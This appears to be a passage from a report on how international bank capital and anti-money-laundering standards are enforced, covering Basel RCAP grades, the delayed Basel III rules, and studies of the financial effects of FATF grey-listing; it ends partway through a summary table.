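The American authorities changed a good deal, but not in securitisation or market risk, the two areas where they had done worst. Their own account, in the Basel Committee's *Post-RCAP follow-up report* (2016), has 30 entries, all on banks' internal ratings of borrowers. Of these, 19 cite binding rules, nearly all of them amended in July 2015. The other 11 cite questions in bank examiners' manuals, which the assessors had declined to count in 2014, when the manuals were generally not public. The report has no entry on securitisation or market risk, and its section for further plans reads "Nil".

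On securitisation, the committee itself moved towards the American position. Six days after it marked the United States down, it issued *Revisions to the securitisation framework* (2014), which named mechanical reliance on outside ratings as a weakness of the old standard. On market risk, the US agencies had promised to consider changes once the committee finished its review. The committee published its revised standard in January 2019, but the American version was still a proposal in late 2026.

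The EU kept both of its best-known exemptions. In 2019 it extended the small-business discount to larger loans. The exemption from the CVA charge also survives. In November 2025 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's national supervisors, was still reviewing how those supervisors handle the excluded contracts with companies outside the EU (Regulation Tomorrow, *EBA issues follow-up peer review report*, 2025).

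The Basel Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025), which lists all reviews up to December 2025, shows no assessment of US or EU risk-based capital rules after 2014, so the 2014 grades had stood for 11 years. In both cases, regulators had been willing to fix technical rules within their own power. The deviations that lowered the grades most were ones lawmakers had deliberately written into statute, and these were much harder to change.

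### Whether strict rules should make up for lax ones

American banks think the method treats their country unfairly. Carney (2025), in *Modernizing the Basel Committee's RCAP*, makes this case on behalf of the American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group. He wants assessors to look at the total capital a country requires and to give credit where it exceeds the Basel minimum.

Carney's best example is the output floor, which limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own risk models. Suppose the standard method gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own models give $60 billion. Under the final Basel III floor of 72.5 percent, the bank must use at least $72.5 billion, so at a ratio of 8 percent it needs $5.8 billion of capital. Under the 100 percent floor that Carney expects American regulators to keep, it needs $8 billion. He also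 points to tougher US surcharges for the largest banks and to annual stress tests. Assessors could still mark the United States down for a technical gap that matters far less than these measures. Das and Byres report that some members have also questioned whether the assessments are too mechanical.

Securitisation supports his argument less than he suggests. He writes that the committee faulted the American formula for departing from the text, not for its results. But the assessors did look at results, and the requirement was materially too low at some large banks, whose creditors get little protection from a high average across all banks.

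Totals are also hard to compare. In 2014 the American floor was set at 100 percent of a measure that left out operational risk (losses from fraud, lawsuits or failed systems) and the CVA charge. The floor in the final Basel III rules is 72.5 percent of a measure that includes both. An assessor who gave credit for the higher percentage would have to work out how much the two omitted items would have added to the measure at each bank.

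A country can also drop rules that are stricter than Basel's. Carney himself calls for the United States to roll back such rules, and says that the case for changing RCAP would then be much weaker. If assessors had given credit for those rules, they would have to regrade the country each time it relaxed one, and the gaps that the credit had offset would remain.

The better method depends on what the grade is for. If foreign governments mainly want to know whether American banks can absorb their own losses, total capital is the better guide, and Carney has a strong case. If they want banks in New York, Frankfurt and Tokyo to face the same cost for the same trade, extra capital held against mortgages does not make up for a lower requirement on derivatives. The committee pursues both aims. It partly addresses Carney's argument by grading each gap on its effect at actual banks, but it does not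 let a country offset a shortfall in one part of the standard with a surplus in another.

### Keeping foreign banks out

A market access penalty denies a laggard entry to a market, or a supply it needs, until it meets a standard. Only a gatekeeper, a government or firm that can withhold something the laggard needs, can impose one. In banking, the main gatekeepers have been the authorities in New York and London.

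The Basel Committee's first accord owed much to the position of the American and British regulators. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, the US Congress wanted banks to hold more capital, and American banks complained that Japanese rivals with less capital could undercut them. Talks in Basel moved slowly, and in January 1987 the American bank regulators and the Bank of England announced that they had agreed on their own common capital standard.

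This changed the options for Japan, whose banks were among the largest in the world and were expanding fast in both cities, where they needed permission from the authorities to open or buy a bank. Those authorities could judge Japanese banks by a standard Japan had no part in writing, unless it joined while it could still shape the terms. Japan joined during 1987, the committee published a draft accord that December, and members adopted the final version in July 1988.

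Japan also won a concession. Its banks owned large blocks of shares bought long before at low prices, and the accord let banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on such holdings towards the lower-quality half of their capital. Tokyo share prices were near their peak, so this made the 8 percent minimum much easier to meet. The order of events suggests that the implied threat brought Japan into the negotiations, but the concession must have made it easier for Japan to agree.

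A scandal later turned this kind of pressure into a formal rule. In July 1991 regulators in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which had hidden enormous losses and laundered money. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers worked largely from London. No single supervisor was responsible for the whole group.

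The Basel Committee responded in 1992 with four minimum standards for international banks:

- A capable home authority should supervise the whole group, including its foreign operations.
- A bank should have the consent of both its home and its host supervisor before it opens an office abroad.
- The home supervisor should have the right to collect information from those foreign offices.
- If a host country finds that a bank or its home supervisor does not meet one of these standards, it may impose restrictions, up to refusing entry.

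The fourth standard lets each host country judge for itself whether the other standards are met. The host needs no vote in Basel and no agreement from the bank's home government, so it can act quickly, but also unfairly.

The United States had already put a similar test into law. In December 1991, after BCCI had secretly gained control of American banks, Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act. The act requires a foreign bank to get approval from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, before opening a branch. To approve a branch, the Fed must generally find that authorities in the bank's home country supervise it comprehensively and on a consolidated basis, meaning as one group across all its subsidiaries and countries. The Fed can also order a foreign bank to close its US offices if the bank lacks such supervision and its home country is not making demonstrable progress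 towards it.

Congress softened the entry test in 1996. The Fed may now approve a branch if the home authorities are actively working towards consolidated supervision. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) got permission for a New York branch this way in 2008. Buying an American bank requires the full standard, and the Fed did not find that ICBC met it until May 2012, when it allowed the bank to buy most of a small American lender. The case shows how a gatekeeper can offer limited access for progress and fuller access for meeting the standard. It is unclear how much the American test added, because China had good reasons of its own to improve supervision in those years.

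This test has no link to RCAP, which does not assess how authorities supervise a bank. European banks kept their American branches after the EU's poor grade in 2014. The Dodd-Frank Act brought the two subjects somewhat closer in 2010. The Fed may now also consider whether a foreign bank's home country has adopted suitable financial regulation, or is making progress towards it, if the bank could threaten American financial stability. But if the United States shut out a major partner's banks, it would have to expect the partner to do the same, and large American banks operate in London and Frankfurt.

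### The late arrival of the final Basel III rules

The committee agreed most of the last part of Basel III in December 2017. It includes the output floor and, with the 2019 revision, new rules for market risk. Members were to apply them from January 2022. In March 2020 the committee moved the date to January 2023 so that banks and supervisors could deal with the pandemic, and gave members until January 2028 to bring in the floor in full. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom all missed the new date as well:

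| | First planned start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 2025 | New proposal of March 2026, not yet final |
| European Union | January 2025 | In force since January 2025, except the market risk rules, which the Commission postponed to 2026 and then to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | January 2025 | Final rules start in January 2027, with those on banks' own market risk models a year later |

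The American delay had domestic causes. In July 2023 the agencies proposed a version that would have raised capital requirements sharply, and banks campaigned hard against it. In March 2026 the agencies replaced it with three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new plan would cut requirements by about 5 percent, while an earlier version could have raised them by 20 percent, according to CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), a Chinese news report.

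The March plan contained no deadline, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that without one, banks' risk teams would struggle to get the money to start work. Banking and housing groups asked for a start no earlier than 2028 (Wolak 2026, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*). At the beginning of December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Fed was preparing to finalise the rules (EconoTimes 2026, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). She aimed to finish by the end of the year.

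Britain and the EU openly tied their later postponements to the American one. When the Bank of England's supervisory arm moved the British start from January 2026 to January 2027, it cited competitiveness and the need for more clarity about American plans. The European Commission delayed the market risk rules twice, both times citing the need for a level playing field. The European Banking Authority has advised national supervisors not to prioritise enforcing a related rule that determines which assets count as held for trading until the full package applies, according to Mondaq's *Regulatory monitoring EU version*.

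Blaming Washington suited both, because their own banks wanted a delay anyway, but the EU's choice of what to postpone supports its explanation. It brought in most of the package in January 2025, when the United States had no final rule, and held back the part that matters most to trading desks, where European banks compete directly with Wall Street. Other members went ahead, with Japan starting in 2024 and Switzerland applying the whole package from January 2025. So one member's delay did spread, but mainly to places and business lines where banks feared losing customers to American rivals. New York's importance gave others a reason to wait in the 2020s, whereas in 1987 it had helped, along with London's, to pull Japan up to a common standard.

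The committee's only remaining response is a grade. Its website will automatically list any member as "non-compliant" if that member has not published final versions of all these rules by 1 January 2028. Once the member publishes them, even if banks do not yet have to follow them, the grade will change to "to be determined" until assessors have done a full review. The assessors would count it as a gap if the rules took effect late.

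## The view that banks and investors do the enforcing

FATF doesn't ask anyone to punish a grey-listed country, yet governments work hard to get off the list, and some rush laws through parliament to stay off it. Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, attributes this to market enforcement, the pressure that arises when banks and investors pull back from a listed country for their own reasons. If she is right, FATF's lack of legal power matters little, because it only has to publish information that banks and investors will act on.

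### From a list to a new law

A New York bank that makes payments for banks in a hundred countries has to assess each country. It could read every mutual evaluation, but each is a long report with 51 separate grades. The grey list reduces all this to a yes or a no and is easy to check, so banks have good reason to use it as a signal of risk.

Suppose FATF lists a country whose banks get their dollars from banks in New York. The New York banks ask more questions about each payment, charge more for loans, and may close accounts. Importers in the listed country wait longer to pay their suppliers. The country's own banks may have opposed strict rules because checking customers costs money and drives some away. Now the lax rules cost them more than strict ones would, so they lobby ministers and legislators to finish FATF's action plan. The government finds its own bankers harder to ignore than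 critics abroad.

The list also affects what banks expect each other to do. A bank that would keep lending to the country knows that its competitors have seen the same list. If they stop lending, its borrower may struggle to refinance, and the loan becomes riskier for that reason alone. So a bank may cut its lending even if it thinks FATF has been too harsh.

According to Morse, this works only if the organisation that publishes the list is a credible judge of a country's policies and the countries it judges are competing for capital.

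A listing gives banks credible information only if FATF lists countries for weak controls and not for being unpopular. The 2000 list left out FATF's own members, so it meets this condition less well than the current list, which has included several of them.

The second condition determines how much a listing can hurt. A country that borrows abroad and trades through foreign banks has a lot to lose. Countermeasures have largely cut off North Korea's banks, so foreign banks have almost nothing left to withdraw.

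### Why a bank may leave a whole country

The most drastic form of pulling back is de-risking, or dropping a whole country or class of customers. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) describes the decision as a trade-off between the cost of checking a customer and the cost of regulatory action if the customer turns out to be a criminal. Spending more on checks reduces the second cost, and the bank does best at the level of checking that minimizes the total. A grey-listing raises the second cost at every level of checking, so the bank has to check more, and the customer may no longer be worth keeping.

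The additional checks can cost a bank several times what it normally spends on maintaining a correspondent account. Collin and colleagues cite a British bank that put the checks on one account at £7,000 to £20,000, compared with a typical maintenance cost of no more than £2,400.

Suppose a London bank holds accounts for 12 banks in a small country and earns £15,000 a year from each. Each account costs £2,400 a year, so the bank makes £151,200. FATF then lists the country, and extra checks add £10,000 per account, which leaves £31,200. But the bank also needs someone who knows the country's companies and courts well enough to interpret what the checks find. If that costs £50,000 a year, the bank loses £18,800 on the country. It closes all 12 accounts, including those of banks that have never handled a suspicious payment. In a larger country with 100 such accounts, the same fees and costs would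 leave a profit of £210,000, and the bank would stay.

The London bank leaves because finding out whether its customers are criminals costs more than their business is worth, even if it suspects none of them. The possible penalties also far exceed the profit on a small account. In 2014 American regulators imposed about $15 billion in fines in such cases, including $8.9 billion on the French bank BNP Paribas for breaching sanctions. In a survey of 298 banks that year by the International Chamber of Commerce, more than 31 percent said they had ended relationships because of the rising cost of compliance. The survey asked about compliance costs in general, not about grey-listing.

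Banks that stay can pass the cost on to customers. *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs 2025), a Federal Reserve discussion paper, found that money-laundering risk affects the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. This is consistent with banks checking hardest where regulators punish them for not checking.

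So market enforcement may be partly the work of governments. According to Collin and colleagues, when the American authorities pass on FATF's findings, banks tend to treat even mild wording as a demand for closer checks. If banks do this because they fear the regulator, a credible list is not enough unless someone is also fining banks.

### Fewer payments

Collin and colleagues looked for the effect in data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. They had monthly counts of customer payments into and out of every country on the network from January 2004 to August 2014. They compared each country's count while it was on FATF's lists with its count at other times, adjusting for worldwide changes in each month and for the country's own long-term trend.

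Before running the analysis, the researchers publicly registered a prediction that payments would fall in both directions. Listed countries did receive 7 to 10 percent fewer payments, but the number they sent did not change consistently. If foreign banks had mainly been closing correspondent accounts, both should have fallen. The result fits better with foreign banks rejecting certain payments into listed countries, such as money from migrants or payments for exports.

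At the time, FATF had three levels of listing, and at the mildest it only called on its members to consider the information it had published. Payments received by countries at that level also fell, by about 8 percent. This is good evidence for Morse's view, because hardly any of the decline can have come from an instruction.

Collin and colleagues found less support for the fear-of-regulators explanation. It implies that payments should fall most from countries with strict supervision, such as the United States. They found no such pattern, and payments from countries with weak controls were, if anything, more likely to fall. However, they measured the number of payments, not their dollar value, and could see each leg of a payment that passed through several countries but not its whole route. They also found only limited evidence of an effect on trade.

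### Smaller inflows of capital

Morse studied the money that foreign banks put into 39 countries from 2010 to 2015, ten of which FATF had listed. According to the summary of her work in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), listing reduced bank inflows by about 15 to 16 percent. With only ten listed countries, one or two unusual cases could shift that average substantially.

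Comparisons of this kind are difficult because a listed country often has other troubles. If a rating agency downgrades a government in the same quarter that FATF lists the country, investors may be leaving because of the downgrade. In an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold addressed this problem with lasso, a machine-learning technique that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They started with 2,842 variables, built from data such as American interest rates, commodity prices and credit ratings. They used lasso to select the variables that best predicted capital inflows and, separately, those that best predicted grey-listing. They then estimated the effect of listing while holding both sets of variables constant.

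Their data cover 89 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies, from 2000 to 2017. Because of missing data, the main estimate uses 81 of these countries, 28 of which FATF had listed. Capital inflows were lower by 7.6 percent of GDP between three quarters before a listing and three quarters after it. Direct investment in companies, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each accounted for a substantial part of the fall.

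This is a large effect. Kida and Paetzold note that only about a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a bigger quarterly drop in the global financial crisis. With the margin of error, the estimate ranges from about 4.6 to 10.5 percent, and it shrinks to 4.8 percent when the period covers one quarter on each side of the listing instead of three. The sample also mixes the current grey list with the harsher list of 2000 to 2006. Residents sending less money abroad may have offset part of the loss. In a simpler comparison, these outflows fell by about 3 percent of GDP when FATF listed a country.

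*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, applied the same technique, and a more flexible one, to newer data. The data covered capital flows from 2000 to 2024 for 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had listed at some point, and the value of payments between banks from 2010 to 2017. Capital inflows fell by 2.3 to 2.6 percent of GDP around a listing, and bank inflows by 1.8 to 2.1 percent.

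The fall in capital inflows in the newer study is about a third of the one that Kida and Paetzold found. The two studies also differ on the direction of outflows, which rose by about 1.8 percent of GDP in the newer one. Both found that inflows fell, but the size of the drop clearly depends on the countries, years and controls that researchers choose. The finding of harm is also disputed. In *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) rerun the models behind it and question the market explanation.

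The newer study also bears on Morse's second condition. After listing, capital inflows fell by 2.5 percent of GDP in countries more open to foreign capital than the median, and by 1.9 percent in the others. They fell by 2.5 percent of GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 1.2 percent in advanced ones, though the drop in advanced economies could be due to chance. Listing seems to reduce inflows more where foreign money matters more, but fairly closed countries also lose a good deal.

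### Separating the listing from what banks already knew

A grey-listing is rarely a surprise because it usually follows a critical report and a year's grace period, so banks can leave before it happens. If they do, comparing the quarters before and after the listing will miss part of the damage. An average over the whole period cannot show how much of the damage came from the listing.

Lagarda and Verastegui therefore made a second set of estimates around the quarter in which FATF published the listing. Using up to four quarters on each side, they fitted one trend line to the quarters before publication and another to the quarters after it. If banks were already leaving, the first line slopes downward. The gap between the two lines at the moment of publication is the estimated effect of the listing itself.

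Suppose a country's inflows fall from 10 percent of GDP to 9.4 percent over the four quarters before its listing. On that trend, they would reach 9.2 percent in the quarter of the listing. If they are instead 7.8 percent, the total fall is 2.2 percentage points, but the listing accounts for only 1.4 of them. The existing decline accounts for the other 0.8.

Across the countries in the study, the gap was 1.25 percent of GDP for bank inflows and 1.43 percent for capital inflows. When the researchers moved the dividing line back to the date of the first public announcement about each country, the gaps grew to 1.55 and 1.60 percent, which suggests that some banks and investors reacted early. Even so, much of the response came only after the official listing.

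Lagarda and Verastegui think the reason is software. Many banks screen payments automatically by sorting countries into risk classes, which they typically update only when FATF publishes its statement. A payment that used to go straight through then waits for an employee to review it. On this account, even an expected listing can cause a sudden drop. The explanation is plausible, but the data show flows of money, not what happens inside a bank. Collin and colleagues found no significant fall before a listing and signs that the effect came with some delay, which fits less well with an overnight change of settings.

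FATF always publishes at the same times of year, so a seasonal dip could look like an effect of listing. To check, Lagarda and Verastegui assigned each country false listing dates, drawn at random from other FATF meetings, and repeated this 500 times. The false dates produced drops close to zero. The small sample is a bigger worry. When the researchers excluded countries that had been listed more than once, they had only 13 listings for bank flows and 25 for capital flows, and the estimated drops were 1.0 and 1.3 percent.

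### The losses in dollars

These percentages refer to different totals, so they are easy to misread. Collin and colleagues measured the fall against the number of payments a country normally receives, and Morse measured it against bank inflows. GDP alone is not enough to convert either figure into dollars. The other two studies both used the GDP of a single quarter. Kida and Paetzold mention this in their description of the data, but give their headline result simply as "percent of GDP".

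A country with an annual GDP of $100 billion produces about $25 billion in a quarter. For that country the estimates come to the following:

| Study | What fell | Share of quarterly GDP | Loss per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows, average around the listing | 7.6% | $1.9 billion |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Capital inflows, average around the listing | 2.3–2.6% | $575–650 million |
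| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank inflows, average around the listing | 1.8–2.1% | $450–525 million |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Capital inflows, drop at publication | 1.43% | $358 million |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank inflows, drop at publication | 1.25% | $313 million |

The 7.6 percent is a share of quarterly GDP. Applying it to annual GDP would give $7.6 billion a quarter, four times too much. The bank and capital figures should not be added together, because a foreign bank's loan can appear in both.

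Lagarda and Verastegui also give annual figures, which can mislead in the other direction. They estimate that bank and capital inflows fell by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 percent of annual GDP. This is an average over all the years in their data for countries that had ever been on the list, including the many quarters when those countries were off it. A country that spent a full year on the list and lost inflows worth 2.3 percent of each quarter's GDP would lose inflows worth 2.3 percent of its annual GDP, or $2.3 billion in the example.

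When a country loses an inflow, its income does not fall by the same amount. If a foreign bank declines to lend $300 million, the country has $300 million less to invest but also owes $300 million less. The harm comes from a factory that is never built, or from the higher interest that a local lender charges. Some of the missing money may also have been dirty, and FATF wants to keep that money out. The data cannot separate lawful from criminal money. Lagarda and Verastegui argue that a drop this broad must have affected a good deal of lawful business, and they also cite work linking grey-listing to less aid and development lending.

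### Incomplete recovery after delisting

If fear of losing money pushes governments to reform, the prospect of getting it back should help too. Lagarda and Verastegui applied their trend-line method to the quarter in which FATF took a country off the list. Capital inflows rose by 0.86 percent of quarterly GDP and bank inflows by 0.76 percent. Across their estimates, the gain at exit was 40 to 70 percent of the drop at entry. In a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, capital inflows would fall by $358 million a quarter at listing and rise by $214 million at delisting, leaving a shortfall of $144 million.

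The cost of checking customers helps explain why so much business might stay away after a country leaves the list. A bank that closed its accounts there has to examine each customer again before reopening them. It pays for this up front, while the income arrives slowly, and it may already have moved its staff to other work. Legal obligations can also outlast the listing, as the EU's extra checks on Monaco did after FATF removed the country from the list in October 2026.

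But the 40 to 70 percent figure measures only the jump when a country leaves the list, so it misses any recovery before or long after that. Foreign banks can see a country working through its action plan, and some may return before FATF removes it from the list. Kida and Paetzold found that inflows bounced back within a few quarters of the initial fall, long before most countries leave the list. Other banks may return years after delisting, outside the period the method covers. The figure is therefore good evidence that delisting does not immediately undo the damage, but weaker evidence that the loss is permanent.

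The estimate for banks is also shaky. Lagarda and Verastegui give two standard errors for the same 0.76 percent gain, 0.45 in one place and 0.65 in another. With either one, the 95 percent margin of error is wide enough to include no recovery. The estimate for capital inflows is firmer.

### Whether the lost money changes the law

Morse also has to show that listed countries reform because of the harm they suffer. She tested this on laws that criminalize terrorist financing. In 2001 the United Nations Security Council required every country to adopt such a law, so a government that still had none in 2010 had ignored a binding duty for nine years. FATF publicly listed more than fifty countries between 2010 and 2015, which gave researchers many cases to compare.

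The question is whether countries without the law adopt it sooner once FATF has listed them than similar unlisted countries do. Political scientists usually answer such questions with duration models, which estimate how likely a country is to act in each period, given that it has not acted yet. These models can include countries that still have no law when the data end, and can count a country as unlisted at first and as listed later. Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. She also found that international banks moved resources away from listed countries.

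These results support both ends of her chain, but they don't show that pressure from banks leads governments to change their laws. FATF also tells a listed country exactly which law is missing, sets a deadline, and asks its officials to report on progress several times a year. A government might pass the law for those reasons even if no bank had closed an account.

A better test would compare listed countries with each other. If bankers do the enforcing, the countries that depend most on foreign money should reform soonest. Lagarda and Verastegui show that open economies lose more, which is part of the evidence, but neither they, Collin and colleagues, nor Kida and Paetzold examined reforms.

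The losses in these studies may also understate the pressure. A government with a lot to lose has a strong reason to finish its reforms during the observation period, and if it succeeds, it is never listed. Listed countries are therefore disproportionately those that cared less or could not act in time, and the measured losses leave out the cases where the threat of listing was enough.

Governments sometimes act because a plenary is approaching. Collin and colleagues mention that in 2012 the Philippines passed a law less than a month before a plenary to avoid a move to the worst level of the list, and that Afghanistan passed one just a day before. Both countries faced a worse listing. Their ministers may have wanted to spare their banks further trouble or to avoid a public rebuke from other governments, and the timing of the votes fits either motive.

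## The view that peer review and learning do the work

In a 2024 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, the political scientists Case-Ruchala and Nance looked for damage from FATF listing in four kinds of international finance and found none that they could distinguish from chance. This makes it puzzling that governments plainly do respond to FATF. Ministers who hurry a law through before a FATF plenary may fear losses that would never have come. In separate work, Nance credits much of FATF's influence to governments reviewing each other, comparing solutions and rewriting the standards as they learn.

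### Ten listed countries or forty-seven

The pair started from Morse's estimate, which they considered the best evidence of harm. Her model used quarterly figures from 2010 to 2015 for cross-border bank liabilities, broadly the deposits and debts outstanding between a country and foreign banks. It controlled for seven other features of each economy, such as inflation and public debt. Dropping every quarter in which a country lacked data on any of the seven cut 3,288 observations to 656. Of the 47 countries FATF had listed, ten remained, alongside 39 it had never listed. Some of the ten had no remaining quarters off the list, so the model could not compare their liabilities before and after listing.

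Case-Ruchala and Nance reran the model in 2020 and added a version with estimated values for the missing figures in 2024. Converted from logarithms into percentages, the results are:

| Sample | Observations | Bank liabilities while listed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten listed countries, with the seven controls | 656 | 14.5% lower |
| The same ten, without controls | 656 | 13.8% lower |
| All 47 listed countries, without controls | 2,680 | 2.9% lower |
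| 37 listed countries, missing controls estimated | 2,500 | 4.8% higher |

Neither of the two larger samples gives a result that differs reliably from zero. Dropping the controls barely changes the estimate for the ten countries, so the pair conclude that the choice of countries produced Morse's result. This inference is reasonable, but controls that make little difference among ten countries could still matter among 47.

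Models of this type have another weakness when countries join a list at different times. Suppose FATF lists country A in 2010 and country B in 2013, and each loses 5 percent of its foreign deposits every year, starting with the year it is listed. Part of the model's estimate for 2013 comes from comparing B with A. Both lose 5 percent that year, so in that comparison listing B appears to have no effect. The 2024 article uses a newer method that compares each group of newly listed countries with countries FATF never listed and averages the results. It also extends the data to cover 2000 to 2020.

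The analysis found no fall distinguishable from zero in bank liabilities, cross-border holdings of shares and bonds, direct investment in companies, or World Bank aid, even several years after listing.

The margins of error are very wide, however. For quarterly bank liabilities, the estimate is a fall of about 9.5 percent, with a 95 percent range from a 35 percent fall to a 26 percent rise. Morse's estimate of a 14.5 percent fall is well inside that range, so the newer method neither confirms nor refutes it. The simpler comparison of all 47 countries is stronger evidence against her estimate, since its range stops at a fall of about 6 percent, but it has the timing problem the newer method was meant to fix. The pair are cautious about their results because FATF rarely lists many countries in the same quarter and the groups are small.

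### Four hundred lists

To find out why money might not move, the two researchers held seven interviews, mostly with people who help banks check their customers. They identified two reasons that earlier work had largely overlooked.

Banks use many lists besides the grey list. One compliance officer, quoted in earlier research, had 35 pages of list titles with twelve to a page, or about 420 lists. They cover subjects such as sanctions, corruption and human rights, and they often differ on which countries are risky. Banks can also buy far more precise information from "know your customer" firms, which sell profiles of individual people and companies. One database holds more than five million profiles. When the founder of one firm searched for an oil and gas company, he found the people behind it and some of their associates. A bank that knows this much about a customer learns little more from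 the customer's country being on the grey list. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of 13 global banks, publishes a questionnaire of 107 questions for banks that open correspondent accounts for one another. Nine of the questions mention FATF, but none is about its lists.

This account is plausible for a large company in a large market, but it is weaker in two other situations. The first is when regulation makes a bank use the lists. The EU's list largely follows FATF's, and an Italian bank has to apply the EU's extra checks however good its own data are. People in the trade also told Case-Ruchala and Nance that they must show regulators that their software includes the FATF list. The researchers suspect that this is box-ticking, but a bank that fears a fine may take it more seriously. The second is when a bank does little business in a country. Precise information costs money, and a bank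 with 12 small accounts in a poor country may find that leaving is cheaper than buying it.

### A forum that rewrites its own rules

Nance's alternative comes from the theory of experimentalist governance. Members agree on broad goals, and each chooses its own way of meeting them. In return, each reports its results and lets the others question them. The group then revises the goals based on what it has learned, and the cycle starts again.

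A rule about exemptions shows how this can work. FATF lets countries exempt a business from customer checks if it handles money only "on an occasional or very limited basis", which is a vague standard. Reviews found that most countries were granting exemptions because the risk seemed low, with little or no evidence. In 2011 FATF published guidance that cited a British rule as an example. Under that rule, the business's financial activity could bring in no more than £64,000 a year and no more than 5 percent of its turnover, and no customer's transaction, or series of linked transactions, could exceed €1,000. A country unsure what limits to set could now copy ones that had worked elsewhere, without FATF having to threaten it.

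Peer review can also correct the reviewers. Delegates from Mexico and the United States told Nance of cases in which they had persuaded the others that a national law came closer to the standard than the assessors first thought, and had won a better grade. A sceptic would call this lobbying, and outsiders would find it hard to tell lobbying from correction.

In this theory, penalties await only those who refuse to take part. In the 1990s FATF pressed two of its own members this way, Turkey for not making money laundering a crime and Austria for allowing anonymous bank accounts. FATF started with letters and visits and kept expulsion as a last resort. It relented once both were cooperating again, before either fully met the standard.

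The black list fits this description quite well, but the grey list fits badly because the governments on it have already promised to cooperate. If grey-listing does financial harm, FATF is penalising countries that are taking part, which it should not do under the theory. Otherwise, the list is little more than closer peer review with a public label. The dispute over financial harm therefore matters as much to Nance's theory as to Morse's.

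### Where the two views make different predictions

If learning drives reform, a country with few foreign banking ties should reform about as readily as any other with the same problems and the same help, whereas market enforcement would give it little reason to act. Learning should also make penalties less necessary over time, even as standards rise. Reforms should last after a country leaves the list, because officials have come to believe in them. If market pressure drove the reforms, there is no reason to expect them to last once that pressure ends.

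The theories also differ on FATF's rules themselves. Morse's takes the rules as given and explains why countries adopt them. Nance expects the rules to change with experience, sometimes against the wishes of powerful members. FATF has changed how it judges countries. It began with a yes-or-no questionnaire that governments answered about themselves, and now sends assessors to judge results. This change supports Nance's theory, but it isn't evidence against Morse's, because an organisation can learn which rules work and still need threats to get countries to adopt them.

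The evidence on foreign banking ties favours Morse. She found that listed countries were ahead of unlisted ones in passing laws against terrorist financing, and their lead seemed to be larger where cross-border bank liabilities were larger. Case-Ruchala and Nance say their null results do not overturn her findings on new laws.

The list of 2000 is also a problem for Nance's view. He considers it FATF's least experimentalist episode and not very effective. Nershi (2021), in *Testing Money Laundering's Economic Costs*, reports that by nearly all accounts the list was extremely successful at changing policy. Of the first 15 places on it, four large offshore centres quickly met every demand and seven more made significant concessions. Only Nauru moved too slowly to avoid full sanctions. Nance can reply, correctly, that members soon abandoned the method because it damaged FATF's legitimacy. That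 makes it a poor way to run an organisation for decades, but it produced FATF's fastest changes in law with less discussion than any of its other instruments.

### Other searches for harm

Robert Kudrle (2009) studied 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007, using both FATF's list and a separate list of tax havens. After a listing, bank assets and liabilities fell in some cases and rose in others, and he concluded that investors probably based their decisions on something other than the lists.

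*Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) used annual data on 126 countries from 1996 to 2014 and found no general stigma effect. Masciandaro had explained on the Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2016) that a listing might even attract business, turning the "stick" into "a carrot". Some wealthy clients want secrecy, and they can use an official list of lightly regulated countries to find it.

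More recently, *The FATF Greylisting Effect On Banking Sector Performance* followed 98 listed countries year by year from 2000 to 2025 and found statistically significant responses in four of 14 banking and economic measures.

Nershi looked at income per head instead of financial flows. She compared each of the nine countries she could study from the list of 2000 and 2001 with a weighted mix of unlisted countries that together had matched it before the listing. Through 2014, six of the nine kept pace with their comparison groups. The other three fell behind, the Bahamas by an average of 19 percent, Dominica by 10 and Israel by 4.

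These losses are probably too large to blame on the list alone. Nershi left out countries hit by wars or financial crises, but she kept Israel, where the second Palestinian uprising and the collapse of technology shares both began in the year of its listing. The Bahamas was on the list for only about a year, yet its income was still behind 14 years after the listing. Nershi suggests that economies built on services suffer more, but Panama had the second-largest service sector of the nine and lost nothing measurable. On the other hand, she had to drop nine of the 23 listed places for lack of data. Most were tiny, and several were offshore centres, where a listing might have done the most damage.

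Nershi also tested whether investors punish money laundering when FATF is not involved. Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, let an estimated €200 billion of dirty money pass through its Estonian branch. After the news broke, foreign holdings of Danish shares and bonds stayed close to those of Denmark's artificial twin. She found no clear effect for Switzerland or Panama after their scandals either, and bank shares did not fall abnormally when newspapers reported a laundering investigation. If investors cared mainly about the risk of dirty money, they should have reacted to these stories, so Nershi concludes that political pressure through FATF mattered more than economic risk. She differs from both Nance and Morse in holding that powerful governments drive both the list and the market's reaction to it.

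### Why the estimates conflict

| Study | Years of data | Listings covered | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 2000–2007 | FATF and tax-haven lists | Bank assets and liabilities | Mixed |
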